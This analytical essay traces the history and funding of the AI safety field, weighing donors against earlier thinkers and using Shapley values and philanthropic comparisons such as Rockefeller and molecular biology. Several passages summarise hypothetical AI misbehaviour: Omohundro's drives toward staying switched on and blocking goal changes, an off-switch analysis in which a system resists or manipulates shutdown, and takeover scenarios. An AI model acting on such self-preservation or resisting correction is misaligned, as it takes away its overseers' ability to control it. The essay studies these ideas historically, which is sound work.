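Changes over time are slightly more informative. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that public attention to AI grew more in the week after Coxon's resignation than in the previous year. Years of grants had not produced a jump like that. Still, Coxon came from the community the donors helped to build, and the groups they fund were ready to spread his warning. Data from a single week can't separate the effect of the news from the effect of those groups publicising it.

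Weiss-Blatt's view of the public fits poorly with Sacks's complaint about distrust. Reletter's *AI PANIC*, a listing for her newsletter, includes her summary of a study on which warnings about AI move people to act, in which she writes that years of "human extinction" messages had "failed to resonate with the public". If so, the donors wasted whatever they spent on those messages, and the distrust must have come largely from somewhere else. Her claim is compatible with the Politico poll, since people may tell a pollster that a danger is real without worrying much about it.

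Fear of intelligent machines is also much older than any of these grants. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warned the AI safety community against taking credit for bringing such ideas into the mainstream. The film *2001: A Space Odyssey* came out in 1968 and *The Terminator* in 1984, the year Moskovitz was born. The public already knew the idea before the donors got involved, so it is harder to credit them with the fear. Who turned that fear into a research field is still an open question, because almost none of the millions of people who saw those films went on to study how to control an AI.

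## The objection that the ideas came before the money

People in AI safety often respond to the donor stories by saying that the arguments came first and wealthy people took them up later. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the field's separation from universities, traces modern alignment work to Yudkowsky.

Three points support the objection. The main writings are older than the large gifts, the donors say that a text or a person convinced them, and people who took none of the money developed similar worries.

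### The dates

The main writings and gifts fall in this order, mostly by Timelines Wiki's dates.

| Year | Writing | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Norbert Wiener, "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" | – |
| 1965 | I. J. Good, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" | – |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge, "The Coming Technological Singularity" | – |
| 2000 | – | The Atkinses back the Singularity Institute |
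| 2001 | Yudkowsky, "Creating Friendly AI" | – |
| 2002–03 | Bostrom, "Existential Risks" and "Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence" | – |
| 2004 | Yudkowsky, "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" | – |
| 2005–06 | – | Thiel gives $100,000 |
| 2008 | Steve Omohundro, "The Basic AI Drives" | – |
| By 2011 | – | Tallinn is a major donor |
| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | – |
| 2015 | – | Musk gives $10 million |
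| 2016 | – | Open Philanthropy makes AI a priority |

Good published his paper before any of the four donors was born. He had already written in 1959 that an intelligence explosion might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Vinge drew heavily on Good's argument in 1993 and, as Burden and colleagues note, considered human extinction a possible result.

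These ideas reached the next generation without a philanthropist's help. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's essay, and 13 did, including the teenage Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky thought another contributor had underestimated how different from people an AI would be, and he began writing a paper. By 2000, the year the Atkinses backed him, the paper had grown into his first long treatment of superintelligence. Since 1995, Bostrom had belonged to the transhumanist mailing list where people discussed these ideas.

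Over the next decade, writers turned a general fear into specific arguments. In "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, wherever those wishes agree. Bostrom imagined a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth and everyone on it into a paperclip factory. He later added, in *Superintelligence*, that telling the machine to stop at a million doesn't solve the problem. It can never be quite certain it has counted correctly, so it has a reason to turn the planet into a device for counting paperclips. Omohundro argued more generally in 2008 that, whatever its goal, a system will usually do better if it stays switched on, gathers resources and stops people from changing that goal.

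Yudkowsky's proposal and Bostrom's original paperclip story appeared before Thiel's first gift, and Omohundro's paper appeared before Tallinn, Musk or Moskovitz funded any AI safety work, so none of the four donors can have paid for the field's basic arguments.

The objection is weaker in the case of the Atkinses. "Creating Friendly AI" came out eleven months after they and Yudkowsky founded the institute, where he was working full time. He was interested in superintelligence before they funded him, but he did his main work on making it safe afterward.

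Paid staff also produced some of the later ideas. In 2015 Nate Soares of MIRI and several colleagues published an analysis of a system with an off switch. If the designers make the system value being switched off too little, it will resist, and if they make it value this too much, it will try to get people to press the switch. If they make it exactly indifferent, it has a reason to take large risks and force a shutdown unless everything goes well. Wiener and Good had worried about controlling machines but had not worked out this problem. By 2015 MIRI had relied on donations for more than a decade.

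### What persuaded the donors

The objection applies to three of the four donors. Tallinn credits Yudkowsky, Musk began his public warnings after reading Bostrom, and Moskovitz and Tuna followed staff whom others had persuaded. Thiel is the exception because he says he was supporting people who were building AGI.

Rich people may prefer to remember being persuaded by a good argument, so their recollections call for some caution. Karnofsky's change of mind is the best documented because he published his objections years before he dropped them.

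A bigger problem for the objection is that earlier donors had paid for some of the work that persuaded later ones. Tallinn read posts that Yudkowsky wrote as part of his job at the Singularity Institute, whose largest known donor at the time was Thiel. *Superintelligence*, which influenced both Musk and Karnofsky, drew largely on ideas from members of MIRI and Bostrom's own institute, according to Campos and Schiff.

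Some people in the field still think the writing deserves nearly all the credit for creating it. In a recent online discussion, one of them said that among the later arrivals whose work he most respects, "0 of them needed hand-holding". He called Yudkowsky's Sequences an "amazing, high quality intervention" and thought the benefits of most movement-building were much less clear. This is a fair objection to recruitment drives, though people recruited by university groups may simply not be among those he admires. It is a poor argument against crediting donors, because Yudkowsky was also paid to write the Sequences.

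Martin Rees was a sceptic who moved towards the field without being a donor. In *Our Final Century* (2003), he placed Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe" and compared belief in the singularity to the Christian belief in the Rapture. In 2012 he co-founded the Cambridge centre with Price and Tallinn. He could have done so without changing his mind about the singularity, since biotechnology worried him more.

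Rees, who had co-founded an institute with one of the donors, also co-edited the book that contains Burden and colleagues' history, a leading ideas-first account. That connection doesn't make the history's dates wrong, but the history covers Bostrom's paperclip example in much more detail than who was paying the salaries.

### Worries from outside the donors' circle

Before Good wrote his paper, the American mathematician Wiener warned the public about machines outwitting their masters. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, his predictions made headlines, and reporters called him a new, better-educated Samuel Butler, the Victorian writer who suggested in 1863 that machines would replace people. Arthur Samuel, an AI expert at IBM, publicly disagreed with him. In 2016 Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe wrote that Wiener had stated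 the problem clearly in 1960 "and we still have not solved it".

Leading computer scientists also gave early warnings. In a book published in 1979, Edward Fredkin discussed how hard it would be to match a smarter machine's goals to human ones. In 1984 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead very powerful machines to put their goals ahead of ours.

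Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, discussed the danger at some length in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*, written after the Singularity Institute had opened but apparently without relying on it. A 2013 MIRI blog post, quoted on Timelines Wiki, describes his analysis as mostly consistent with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, with one large difference. Posner feared that machines would become self-aware, reconsider their goals and refuse to let a "dumber species" boss them around, whereas Bostrom's paperclip machine is dangerous because it never reconsiders its goal.

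The best evidence for this objection is that several able people with no known connection to the donors thought intelligent machines might escape human control, so the worry did not depend on anyone's grants.

Independent cases are much harder to find among people who joined the field later. One researcher counted about a dozen people who had attended his college between 2017 and 2020 and now work full time in AI safety, far more than from other colleges at the same university. He suspected "social contagion". If he is right, the few thousand people now in the field don't count as separate confirmations of the worry. Most of them heard it from someone else, often at a meeting, course or club that the donors had paid for.

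Academics also built a neighbouring field, machine ethics, by more ordinary means. A magazine article introduced the term in 1987, the main American AI association held a symposium on the subject in 2005, and Oxford University Press published a book on teaching robots right from wrong in 2008. But researchers in machine ethics mostly didn't study self-improving machines or human extinction, and people who wanted to work on those subjects had to find institutions of their own.

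### The claim that companies invented the worry

Weiss-Blatt criticizes philanthropists, while other critics think AI companies spread the fear of extinction for profit. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares these companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in December 1953 and decided to respond to the evidence about smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead flood public debate with possible future risks.

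The journalist Garrison Lovely had answered an earlier version of this claim in December 2024. He reasoned that if talk of extinction helped big technology companies, their leaders would be the ones promoting it most. He reviewed their public statements and found that Musk was the only current head of such a company who said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving soon. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia compared the technology to a microwave oven.

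The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind warned of extinction, and Lovely thinks they meant it, partly because of the timing. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He played the danger down as the company grew, whereas someone using it as a sales pitch would be expected to talk about it more. An employee at one of the leading companies told Lovely that the founders' worry was usually "quite a genuine concern".

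One of Lovely's readers replied that Altman's record also fits a more cynical reading, in which he used the fear to raise money for OpenAI and dropped it once that was more profitable. Lovely largely agreed that this was possible and said that OpenAI had probably gained most from the hype. His survey is good evidence that the industry as a whole did not invent the worry, but it is weaker evidence about any one company and doesn't cover the philanthropists. Kayser-Bril wrote in his title that existential risk "became" a strategy, and a company can use an idea much older than itself.

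### Who gets to say they founded it

In November 2023 Scott Alexander defended effective altruism by listing its achievements. He wrote that its members had "founded the field of AI safety, and incubated it from nothing".

The first half of Alexander's claim can't be right, because Campos and Schiff date the movement's name to 2011, when the Singularity Institute was eleven years old and Bostrom's institute was six. One of Alexander's readers recalled that the people who first worried about AI were futurists, technophiles and transhumanists, many of them strongly libertarian. Another said that much of the recent attention had gone to people who had held the same views for twelve years or more. A third made the same complaint about charity, which people were doing "before the cool kids relabeled it as EA". The second half of Alexander's claim is more defensible, because after 2015 the movement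 supplied much of the money and many of the recruits for a field that already existed.

Critics in the same discussion turned the boast into an accusation. One called the fear of AI a cult, in which a small group had gained "incredible influence in a short period of time" through speculation. Another asked whether the movement's claimed part in training AI on human feedback, which made ChatGPT possible, had made the danger better or worse. He compared the story to a Greek tragedy in which the hero brings about the fate he is trying to escape. Anyone who wants to argue that a rich movement manufactured the field can also quote Alexander's sentence as an admission.

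Another insider, a researcher who joined the field after 2014, credited eleven people with setting up its early institutions and ideas by about 2015, but warned that he was relying partly on gossip. His list includes Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Hanson, Karnofsky and Alexander, but none of the donors Thiel, Tallinn, Musk and Moskovitz. Several people on the list nevertheless needed a donor. Karnofsky's main contribution was deciding where Moskovitz's money went, Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind with Thiel as an early investor, and Geoff Anders led Leverage Research, which Thiel funded for years.

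Having an idea early also doesn't mean persuading people of it. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* had once dismissed AI as a "nothingburger" but now thought the safety community had been right about how fast it would improve. Watching AI get better seems to have changed his mind, rather than a grant or an essay. He wrote that whether the community had done much to change the risk was a different debate.

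### Which ideas the money kept

Some people in the field think funding has shaped what its members believe. In the discussion where the researcher gave his list, one participant guessed that people with original ideas now get "selected out/drowned out", or that "social and financial incentives" push them towards mainstream views. The researcher wondered whether effective altruism's "takeover" had changed the kind of person the field attracts. He thought work on today's machine learning systems had won over effective altruists, but had not produced results impressive enough to displace the older, more theoretical approach elsewhere. One of Alexander's readers said he had been interested when the subject belonged to a few obsessive bloggers, "but now it's all about getting a sweet fellowship".

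Nobody in these exchanges gave an example of a good idea abandoned for lack of a grant. Such examples would be hard to find, because most people who give up on an idea don't publish the fact. People who have been in a field since its early days also tend to think it was better then. Still, the complaint is plausible when one organisation supplies most of the outside money. The people making it also believe in the field's ideas and have no reason to help its opponents.

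More money didn't always spread the original ideas, either. Another participant ran about eight retreats for some 60 people in 2022 and 2023 and got to know at least half of them well enough to judge what they understood. He thought only two had a good grasp of the central problems of alignment, and that introductory courses were giving many people a watered-down version of the ideas. His standard may be severe, but his experience suggests that a donor can pay for a larger field without increasing the number of people who understand the arguments that started it.

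### Why Good's argument lay idle

Defenders of the donor-centred account can accept every date in the table and still reply that a field is more than a set of ideas. Good's career is their best example. In 1970 he said he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications of superintelligent machines, and the safeguards, by 1980. He proposed an association for the purpose, but nobody founded one for at least twenty years. In 1982 he sketched a machine that would work out ethical principles from many examples of conduct that people called ethical. Thirty-three years later, Musk's programme paid Russell and others to study how machines might learn human values.

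Vinge's readers could also find his argument persuasive and still leave the work to others. One early participant in the field recalls reading a Vinge novel in 1994, as a first-year student, and worrying about an AI takeover. He assumed that plenty of smarter people would work on the problem, so he went into cryptography. Vinge himself, a professor of computer science, replied to comments on his essay in 1998 but seems never to have worked with anyone in AI safety.

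The same participant asked why founding the field fell to "a bunch of kids/students" when established researchers had founded cryptography and game theory. Someone replied that older people have more to lose. Patrons mattered more because the founders were not established researchers. A professor can pursue a new interest on an existing salary, but Yudkowsky had no formal education after high school and no university was likely to hire him.

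Bioethics also shows that the money can come before some of the central texts. The Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute in 1971, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars. Muehlhauser recounts that its early recruits then wrote two of the field's most influential documents. One was a textbook that happened to be available when medical schools began to require courses. European doctors faced the same new technologies and moral problems as American ones, but their professional societies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier authorities while those in America became a powerful new profession.

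However, Baker attributes that difference to authority, not money, and the reply about Good has a similar weakness. Good had no patron, but there was also no machine at the time that anyone needed to fear. Burden and colleagues consider Rees's early scepticism perfectly reasonable, because nobody yet had the formal tools or observations to support such large claims. They reproduce an estimate that the computing power used to train leading AI systems doubled about every two years until 2010 and then, for several years, every 5.7 months. Even if a foundation had hired twenty people to study superintelligence in 1970, they might have produced very little useful research.

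Expecting human-level AI soon wasn't enough to get people working on its safety either. Some of the first AI researchers thought they would build it between the 1950s and the 1970s. They had jobs, computers and colleagues, but nobody whose job was to think about safety, and most of them showed little interest in it.

A funded field can also provide an argument with critics who take it seriously, which its author can't do alone. Good's version of the argument went almost fifty years without them. Burden and colleagues describe a good deal of criticism from after 2014. Paul Christiano questioned whether AI would improve in one sudden leap, because new technologies usually follow slightly worse versions. Ben Garfinkel pointed out that a flaw found in most possible designs may be absent from the one people choose. For example, most ways of arranging an aeroplane's windows leave at least one open,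 but nobody builds such a plane. Burden and colleagues think the case for worry survives these criticisms and is stronger for them.

The objection therefore refutes the claim that donors invented the worry, and it seriously weakens any claim that they chose the field's basic arguments. It doesn't refute the claim that their money turned a literature into a profession, and it offers little evidence about which parts of that literature would have lasted without them. The reply also doesn't prove that the money had to come from billionaires. Muehlhauser found that the environmental and animal advocacy movements grew mostly through large numbers of small donors. The Singularity Institute had small donors too, but judging whether they could have kept it open would require the institute's accounts, not a list of publications.

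## What would have happened without each donor

The simplest way to judge how much a donor mattered is to imagine the same history without him. In *Shapley values*, Sempere (2019) defines a person's counterfactual impact as the value of the world with that person minus its value without them. By this measure, Thiel gets credit for everything the Singularity Institute did after 2006 if it would have closed that year without his money, but almost none if someone else would have paid the same bills.

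The test fails when two people could each have done the same thing. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus at roughly the same time. The world would have got calculus from one without the other, so the test gives neither man any credit. It also gives no credit to two donors who would each fund an institute if the other didn't, even though the institute would close without both of them.

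The test can also assign too much credit in total. Suppose other people gave their $100,000 to Thiel's first matching drive only because he had promised to match it. The drive would have raised nothing if either his offer or their gifts had been missing, so each side can claim credit for the whole $200,000, and the claims add up to twice what the institute received.

### Averaging over every order of arrival

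Sempere prefers the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. Each person's share is the average of what they add when they join, taken over every order in which the people involved could join one at a time. In the matching drive, the side that joins first adds nothing and the side that joins second adds $200,000. Each side comes second in one of the two orders, so each is credited with $100,000, and the shares add up to the real total.

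If one thinker and one donor can achieve nothing apart, the same arithmetic gives each of them half the credit. If there is also a second donor who is just as willing to pay, the three can arrive in six orders. In each order, one person's arrival first brings the thinker and a donor together.

| Order of arrival | Whose arrival gets the work started |
|---|---|
| Thinker, donor A, donor B | Donor A |
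| Thinker, donor B, donor A | Donor B |
| Donor A, thinker, donor B | Thinker |
| Donor B, thinker, donor A | Thinker |
| Donor A, donor B, thinker | Thinker |
| Donor B, donor A, thinker | Thinker |

The thinker gets the work started in four of the six orders and each donor in one, so the thinker's share is 2/3 and each donor's is 1/6. With two interchangeable thinkers and one donor, the donor gets 2/3 and each thinker 1/6. Sempere does a similar calculation for an organisation with one job to fill and several equally good applicants. With three applicants, the organisation's share rises to 3/4 and each applicant's falls to 1/12.

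Credit therefore depends on how scarce a contribution was. A donor deserves little credit if others would have given the money, however large his cheque, and so does a thinker if many others would have had the idea. This is a problem for the ideas-first account, because Wiener, Minsky and others came to the worry independently, which suggests that people capable of having it were fairly common. People willing to spend years working out the details, as Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, were much rarer.

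The method ignores the order in which donors gave. Sempere considers this an advantage, because it stops donors from timing their gifts to get more credit. But it is a serious omission in the history of a field, because someone who gives when a subject looks absurd takes a risk that later donors don't, and may make it easier for them to follow.

The shares also depend on how a writer groups people. The two donors in the table get a third of the credit between them if they are counted separately, but half if a journalist treats them as one party, "the billionaires", even though the history is the same. Calculating the shares requires estimating what each combination of people would have achieved, which nobody can do accurately for AI safety. The fractions help show which facts matter, but it would be silly to calculate Thiel's percentage.

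### The four donors

What would have happened without each donor depends mostly on how far the work had progressed when the donor got involved and who else might have funded it. The entries in the last column of this table are judgements.

| Donor and first gift | Work already under way | Other funders at the time | Probably delayed or lost without the donor (judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thiel, 2005–06 | The Singularity Institute, five years old; the early papers of Yudkowsky and Bostrom; Bostrom's new institute at Oxford | The Atkinses at the start; small donors; for Oxford, James Martin | The Singularity Summit, and several years of growth at the Singularity Institute |
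| Tallinn, by 2011 | Both institutes; the Summit; LessWrong | Thiel and a few mid-sized donors | The Cambridge centre's work on AI; later, many small groups |
| Musk, January 2015 | Bostrom's *Superintelligence*; the Cambridge centre; the Future of Life Institute and its open letter | Tallinn; Thiel, about to stop; Open Philanthropy, still investigating | A year or two of academic grants; much of the publicity |
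| Moskovitz and Tuna, 2015 | All of these, plus the 37 projects in Musk's programme | Musk and Tallinn; later Buterin and, briefly, Bankman-Fried | Most of the field's growth over the next decade |

How much Thiel mattered depends on whether the Singularity Institute could have found another large donor in 2006. It would probably have survived on less money, since it had a fundraiser on staff and Robert Zahra soon gave almost as much as Thiel. Yudkowsky would very likely have kept writing, though he might have needed another job while he wrote the Sequences. The Summit, which Thiel helped to found, is less likely to have happened without him.

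By 2011, Tallinn's money would have been easier to replace than his conversation with Price in the taxi. Price and Rees might still have started a centre without him, but it would probably have focused more on biotechnology. Without Tallinn's later grants, the field would have had somewhat less money and depended a good deal more on Moskovitz.

In 2015, Musk and Moskovitz were almost like the two interchangeable donors in the example. Karnofsky worried that Musk's $10 million had left Open Philanthropy with little to do, which suggests that he would have funded similar research if Musk hadn't. He would have needed time, because his staff were still studying the field. The simple counterfactual test therefore gives Musk little credit for the grants, while the Shapley value gives him a reasonable share. His fame was much harder to replace, since few other people who were worried about AI could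 make headlines with one sentence.

Nobody could have replaced Moskovitz and Tuna over the following ten years. Musk gave the field nothing comparable again, Bankman-Fried's fund lasted less than a year, and Buterin's fortune went mainly to one institute. By then many researchers and organisers needed money and there was only one very large donor, so this period looks like the case in which the donor gets 2/3. The couple's advantage has probably shrunk since ChatGPT appeared, because governments and AI companies now have their own reasons to pay for safety research. It will shrink further if Anthropic's founders and staff give away what they have promised.

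Imagining the field without one donor but with all the others understates the importance of the early donors. Thiel's money supported the writing that persuaded Tallinn, so without Thiel, Tallinn might not have become involved either, and some of what followed might not have happened. But the arguments could also reach rich people through work at Oxford, much of which a different donor had funded.

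### James Martin

James Martin wrote about technology and brought computing to businesses and governments. In June 2005, six months before Thiel's first matching drive, he gave Oxford £60 million (then about $100 million) for a new interdisciplinary school, as Physics Today's *Oxford tackles the future* (2005) reported. Oxford Martin School's *Dr James Martin* describes this as the largest gift in the university's history of more than 900 years. The school housed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute from 2005.

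Martin gave more than 60 times what Thiel's foundation gave MIRI over a decade, but only part of Martin's money can have helped Bostrom. CORDIS's *New Oxford research centre to tackle the world's greatest problems* describes an endowment of £3 million a year for the whole school, which covered subjects well beyond AI. Physics Today gives global warming and shorter working hours as examples of these subjects.

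Bostrom wrote his early papers before Martin's gift, but the institute gave him colleagues, and some of their ideas went into *Superintelligence*. Without Martin, Bostrom would probably have written the book later, or written a thinner one, unless Oxford had found him another patron. That seems possible, since large universities are good at raising money.

Martin also intended something close to what he did, since he wanted leading thinkers to work on risks that "could threaten the future of humanity itself", in the words quoted by CORDIS. If creating a field requires intending to, Martin has a better claim than Thiel to have created AI safety, though he intended a school for large problems in general, not a field devoted to AI.

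We can only guess why so few accounts mention him. His gift went to a university, which decided how to use it, so grant records don't connect him directly to AI safety. He had no AI company and no public quarrel with the people he had funded. He also lived outside the Silicon Valley circles that reporters were investigating. As a British benefactor who also worried about overspecialised academics, he doesn't fit accounts that explain the field by the fears of PayPal and Facebook millionaires.

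### Rockefeller and molecular biology

Historians have argued since 1982 about a similar question in the older field of molecular biology. From 1933 to 1951 the Rockefeller Foundation paid physicists and chemists to apply their instruments to living matter. Warren Weaver, the mathematician who ran the programme, gave the field its name.

The claim that a donor created a field is popular among people who write about giving. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* describes the foundation as "almost singlehandedly rooting this new field". The forum post *A report on scientific branch creation* says that Weaver himself "basically created" it. The Rockefeller Archive Center, which might have an interest in claiming more, says only that research the foundation supported "had enabled the emergence" of the field.

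Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976), which draws on the foundation's archives, describes Weaver as a "manager of science" who drew up a plan, chose projects that fitted it and looked for people to carry them out. This was new for a foundation. In the 1920s the foundation had mostly given capital to a few leading universities and let them spend it, partly for fear that the public would accuse it of dictating to scientists.

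Before Weaver, Kohler writes, the foundation gave the job to Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist who wanted to develop the basic science behind agriculture and forestry. Had Spoehr not resigned in August 1931, the same fortune might have gone to that science, so Kohler treats the choice of fields as a historical accident. Moskovitz and Tuna's choice of fields depended on their staff in much the same way.

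Weaver was modest about his own impact. He wrote in 1936 that a considerable part of his grants had increased the quantity of research without changing its nature, but that some work "would not have occurred" without the programme. He also preferred to redirect established disciplines, above all biochemistry. He called biophysics an "orphan subject" because young physicists could not count on permanent jobs in it. Fixing this would have required professorships, laboratories and training, which the foundation was unwilling to pay for in 1938. Open Philanthropy funded this kind of work for AI safety.

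Lily Kay, in *The Molecular Vision of Life* (1993), gives the foundation a larger role. She argues that molecular biology came from "systematic efforts by key scientists and their supporting foundations" to steer biology towards a vision they already had. She treats scientists and patrons together, as Gleiberman does with effective altruism's founders and funders.

In 1982, Pnina Abir-Am challenged the view that the Rockefeller Foundation had played a central role. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am accepts that the foundation sped up the use of molecular methods, but denies that this made it important to the rise of a separate discipline in the 1960s. By then the Second World War had made governments the leading patrons of science. Four other historians each published a reply. CSPO's *Science Spawned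 by Foundations* reports that critics have also asked whether the foundation concentrated power unfairly and dropped promising research, so complaints like those about Coefficient Giving have a long history.

The disagreement is partly about what "molecular biology" means. *Bio-R/evolution in historiographic perspective* traces these disputes to the lack of any shared understanding of the term. If it means using physicists' tools on cells, the field began in the 1930s, when the Rockefeller Foundation was funding it. If it means a discipline with its own institutes and members, the field began after the war, when other money was available. Rheinberger (2012), in *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology*, credits the foundation with a vital role in "setting the stage", but describes how the main discoveries of the 1950s came from collaborations between Cambridge, Paris, California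 and several other centres.

Molecular biology's history can also be told through its ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005) traces the field to geneticists, physicists and chemists who converged on the problem of inheritance. The geneticist Hermann Muller wrote in 1936 that he could not analyse genes any further without physicists and chemists, and asked, "Who will volunteer to do so?" Max Delbrück was among the physicists who took up the problem, and Weaver is mentioned mainly for naming the field. But Rheinberger notes that Delbrück held a Rockefeller fellowship at Caltech. A full account therefore needs both the scientific papers, which show the question that interested him, and the grant records, which show the fellowship.

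The evidence suggests that Rockefeller brought the field forward by some years and influenced its methods. But physicists were already curious about heredity, and postwar governments would have paid for much of the later work.

### Muehlhauser's other fields

Muehlhauser came to a similar conclusion about bioethics. He estimates that its funders spent only $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s, and his impression is that the field would have grown much more slowly without the philanthropists among them. His conclusions about his other cases are rougher because he studied them more quickly, spending less than ten hours on one of them.

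Muehlhauser is most confident about geriatrics, the medicine of old age, where he has little doubt that the John A. Hartford Foundation greatly sped up the field's growth. Geriatrics already had journals, textbooks and professional societies in America by the early 1980s, when the foundation decided to devote itself almost entirely to the subject. By 2012 it had made 560 grants worth $451 million. Moskovitz and Tuna's role in AI safety looks much the same, in that they sped up the growth of a field that already existed.

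Donors to the conservative legal movement had to learn how to spend their money well. Henry Manne, a law professor, raised funds to teach economics to lawyers and judges, and by 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one of his seminars. The Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Manne and then became the field's largest funder for decades. Other conservative donors put millions of dollars into regional law firms that won few important cases. The donors changed course after a critical report in 1980, and a second generation of firms did much better. An estimate of what would have happened without a donor has to allow for the possibility that another donor with the same fortune would have wasted it.

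Muehlhauser traces neoliberalism, the revival of free-market economics, to a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938. Its supporters spent decades cultivating academics and journalists, and had an alternative ready when high inflation and unemployment discredited the prevailing economics in the 1970s. He thinks they may have succeeded mainly because their policies benefited large companies and rich people, who could afford to promote them. AI safety had no such natural backers in its early years, so willing donors were scarcer.

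Environmentalism shows that a list of early grants can be misleading about who created a movement. Foundations gave seed money to virtually every environmental organisation that started in the 1960s and early 1970s, but they seem to have had almost nothing to do with most of the roughly 12,000 local events on the first Earth Day in 1970. The share of Americans who wanted the government to pay more attention to pollution had risen from 17 per cent to 53 per cent in five years. The modern campaign against factory farming also owes much to two books, Ruth Harrison's *Animal Machines* (1964) and Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), which Singer wrote after reading Harrison's.

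Philanthropists largely kept cryonics and molecular nanotechnology going for decades, yet both fields barely grew. By the time Muehlhauser wrote, cryonics companies had frozen only about 250 people. When the American government set up a large nanotechnology programme in 2003, it mostly excluded Eric Drexler, who had started the field, and funded more conventional chemistry and materials science. Quarrels with neighbouring scientists may have hurt both fields, but Muehlhauser allows that their claims may simply have been too doubtful. AI safety had some of the same handicaps in 2010. For example, its supporters liked to write for the public and had few friends among AI researchers. If deep learning had stalled soon afterwards, AI safety might well have remained a small field that most scientists ignored, even with the same donors.
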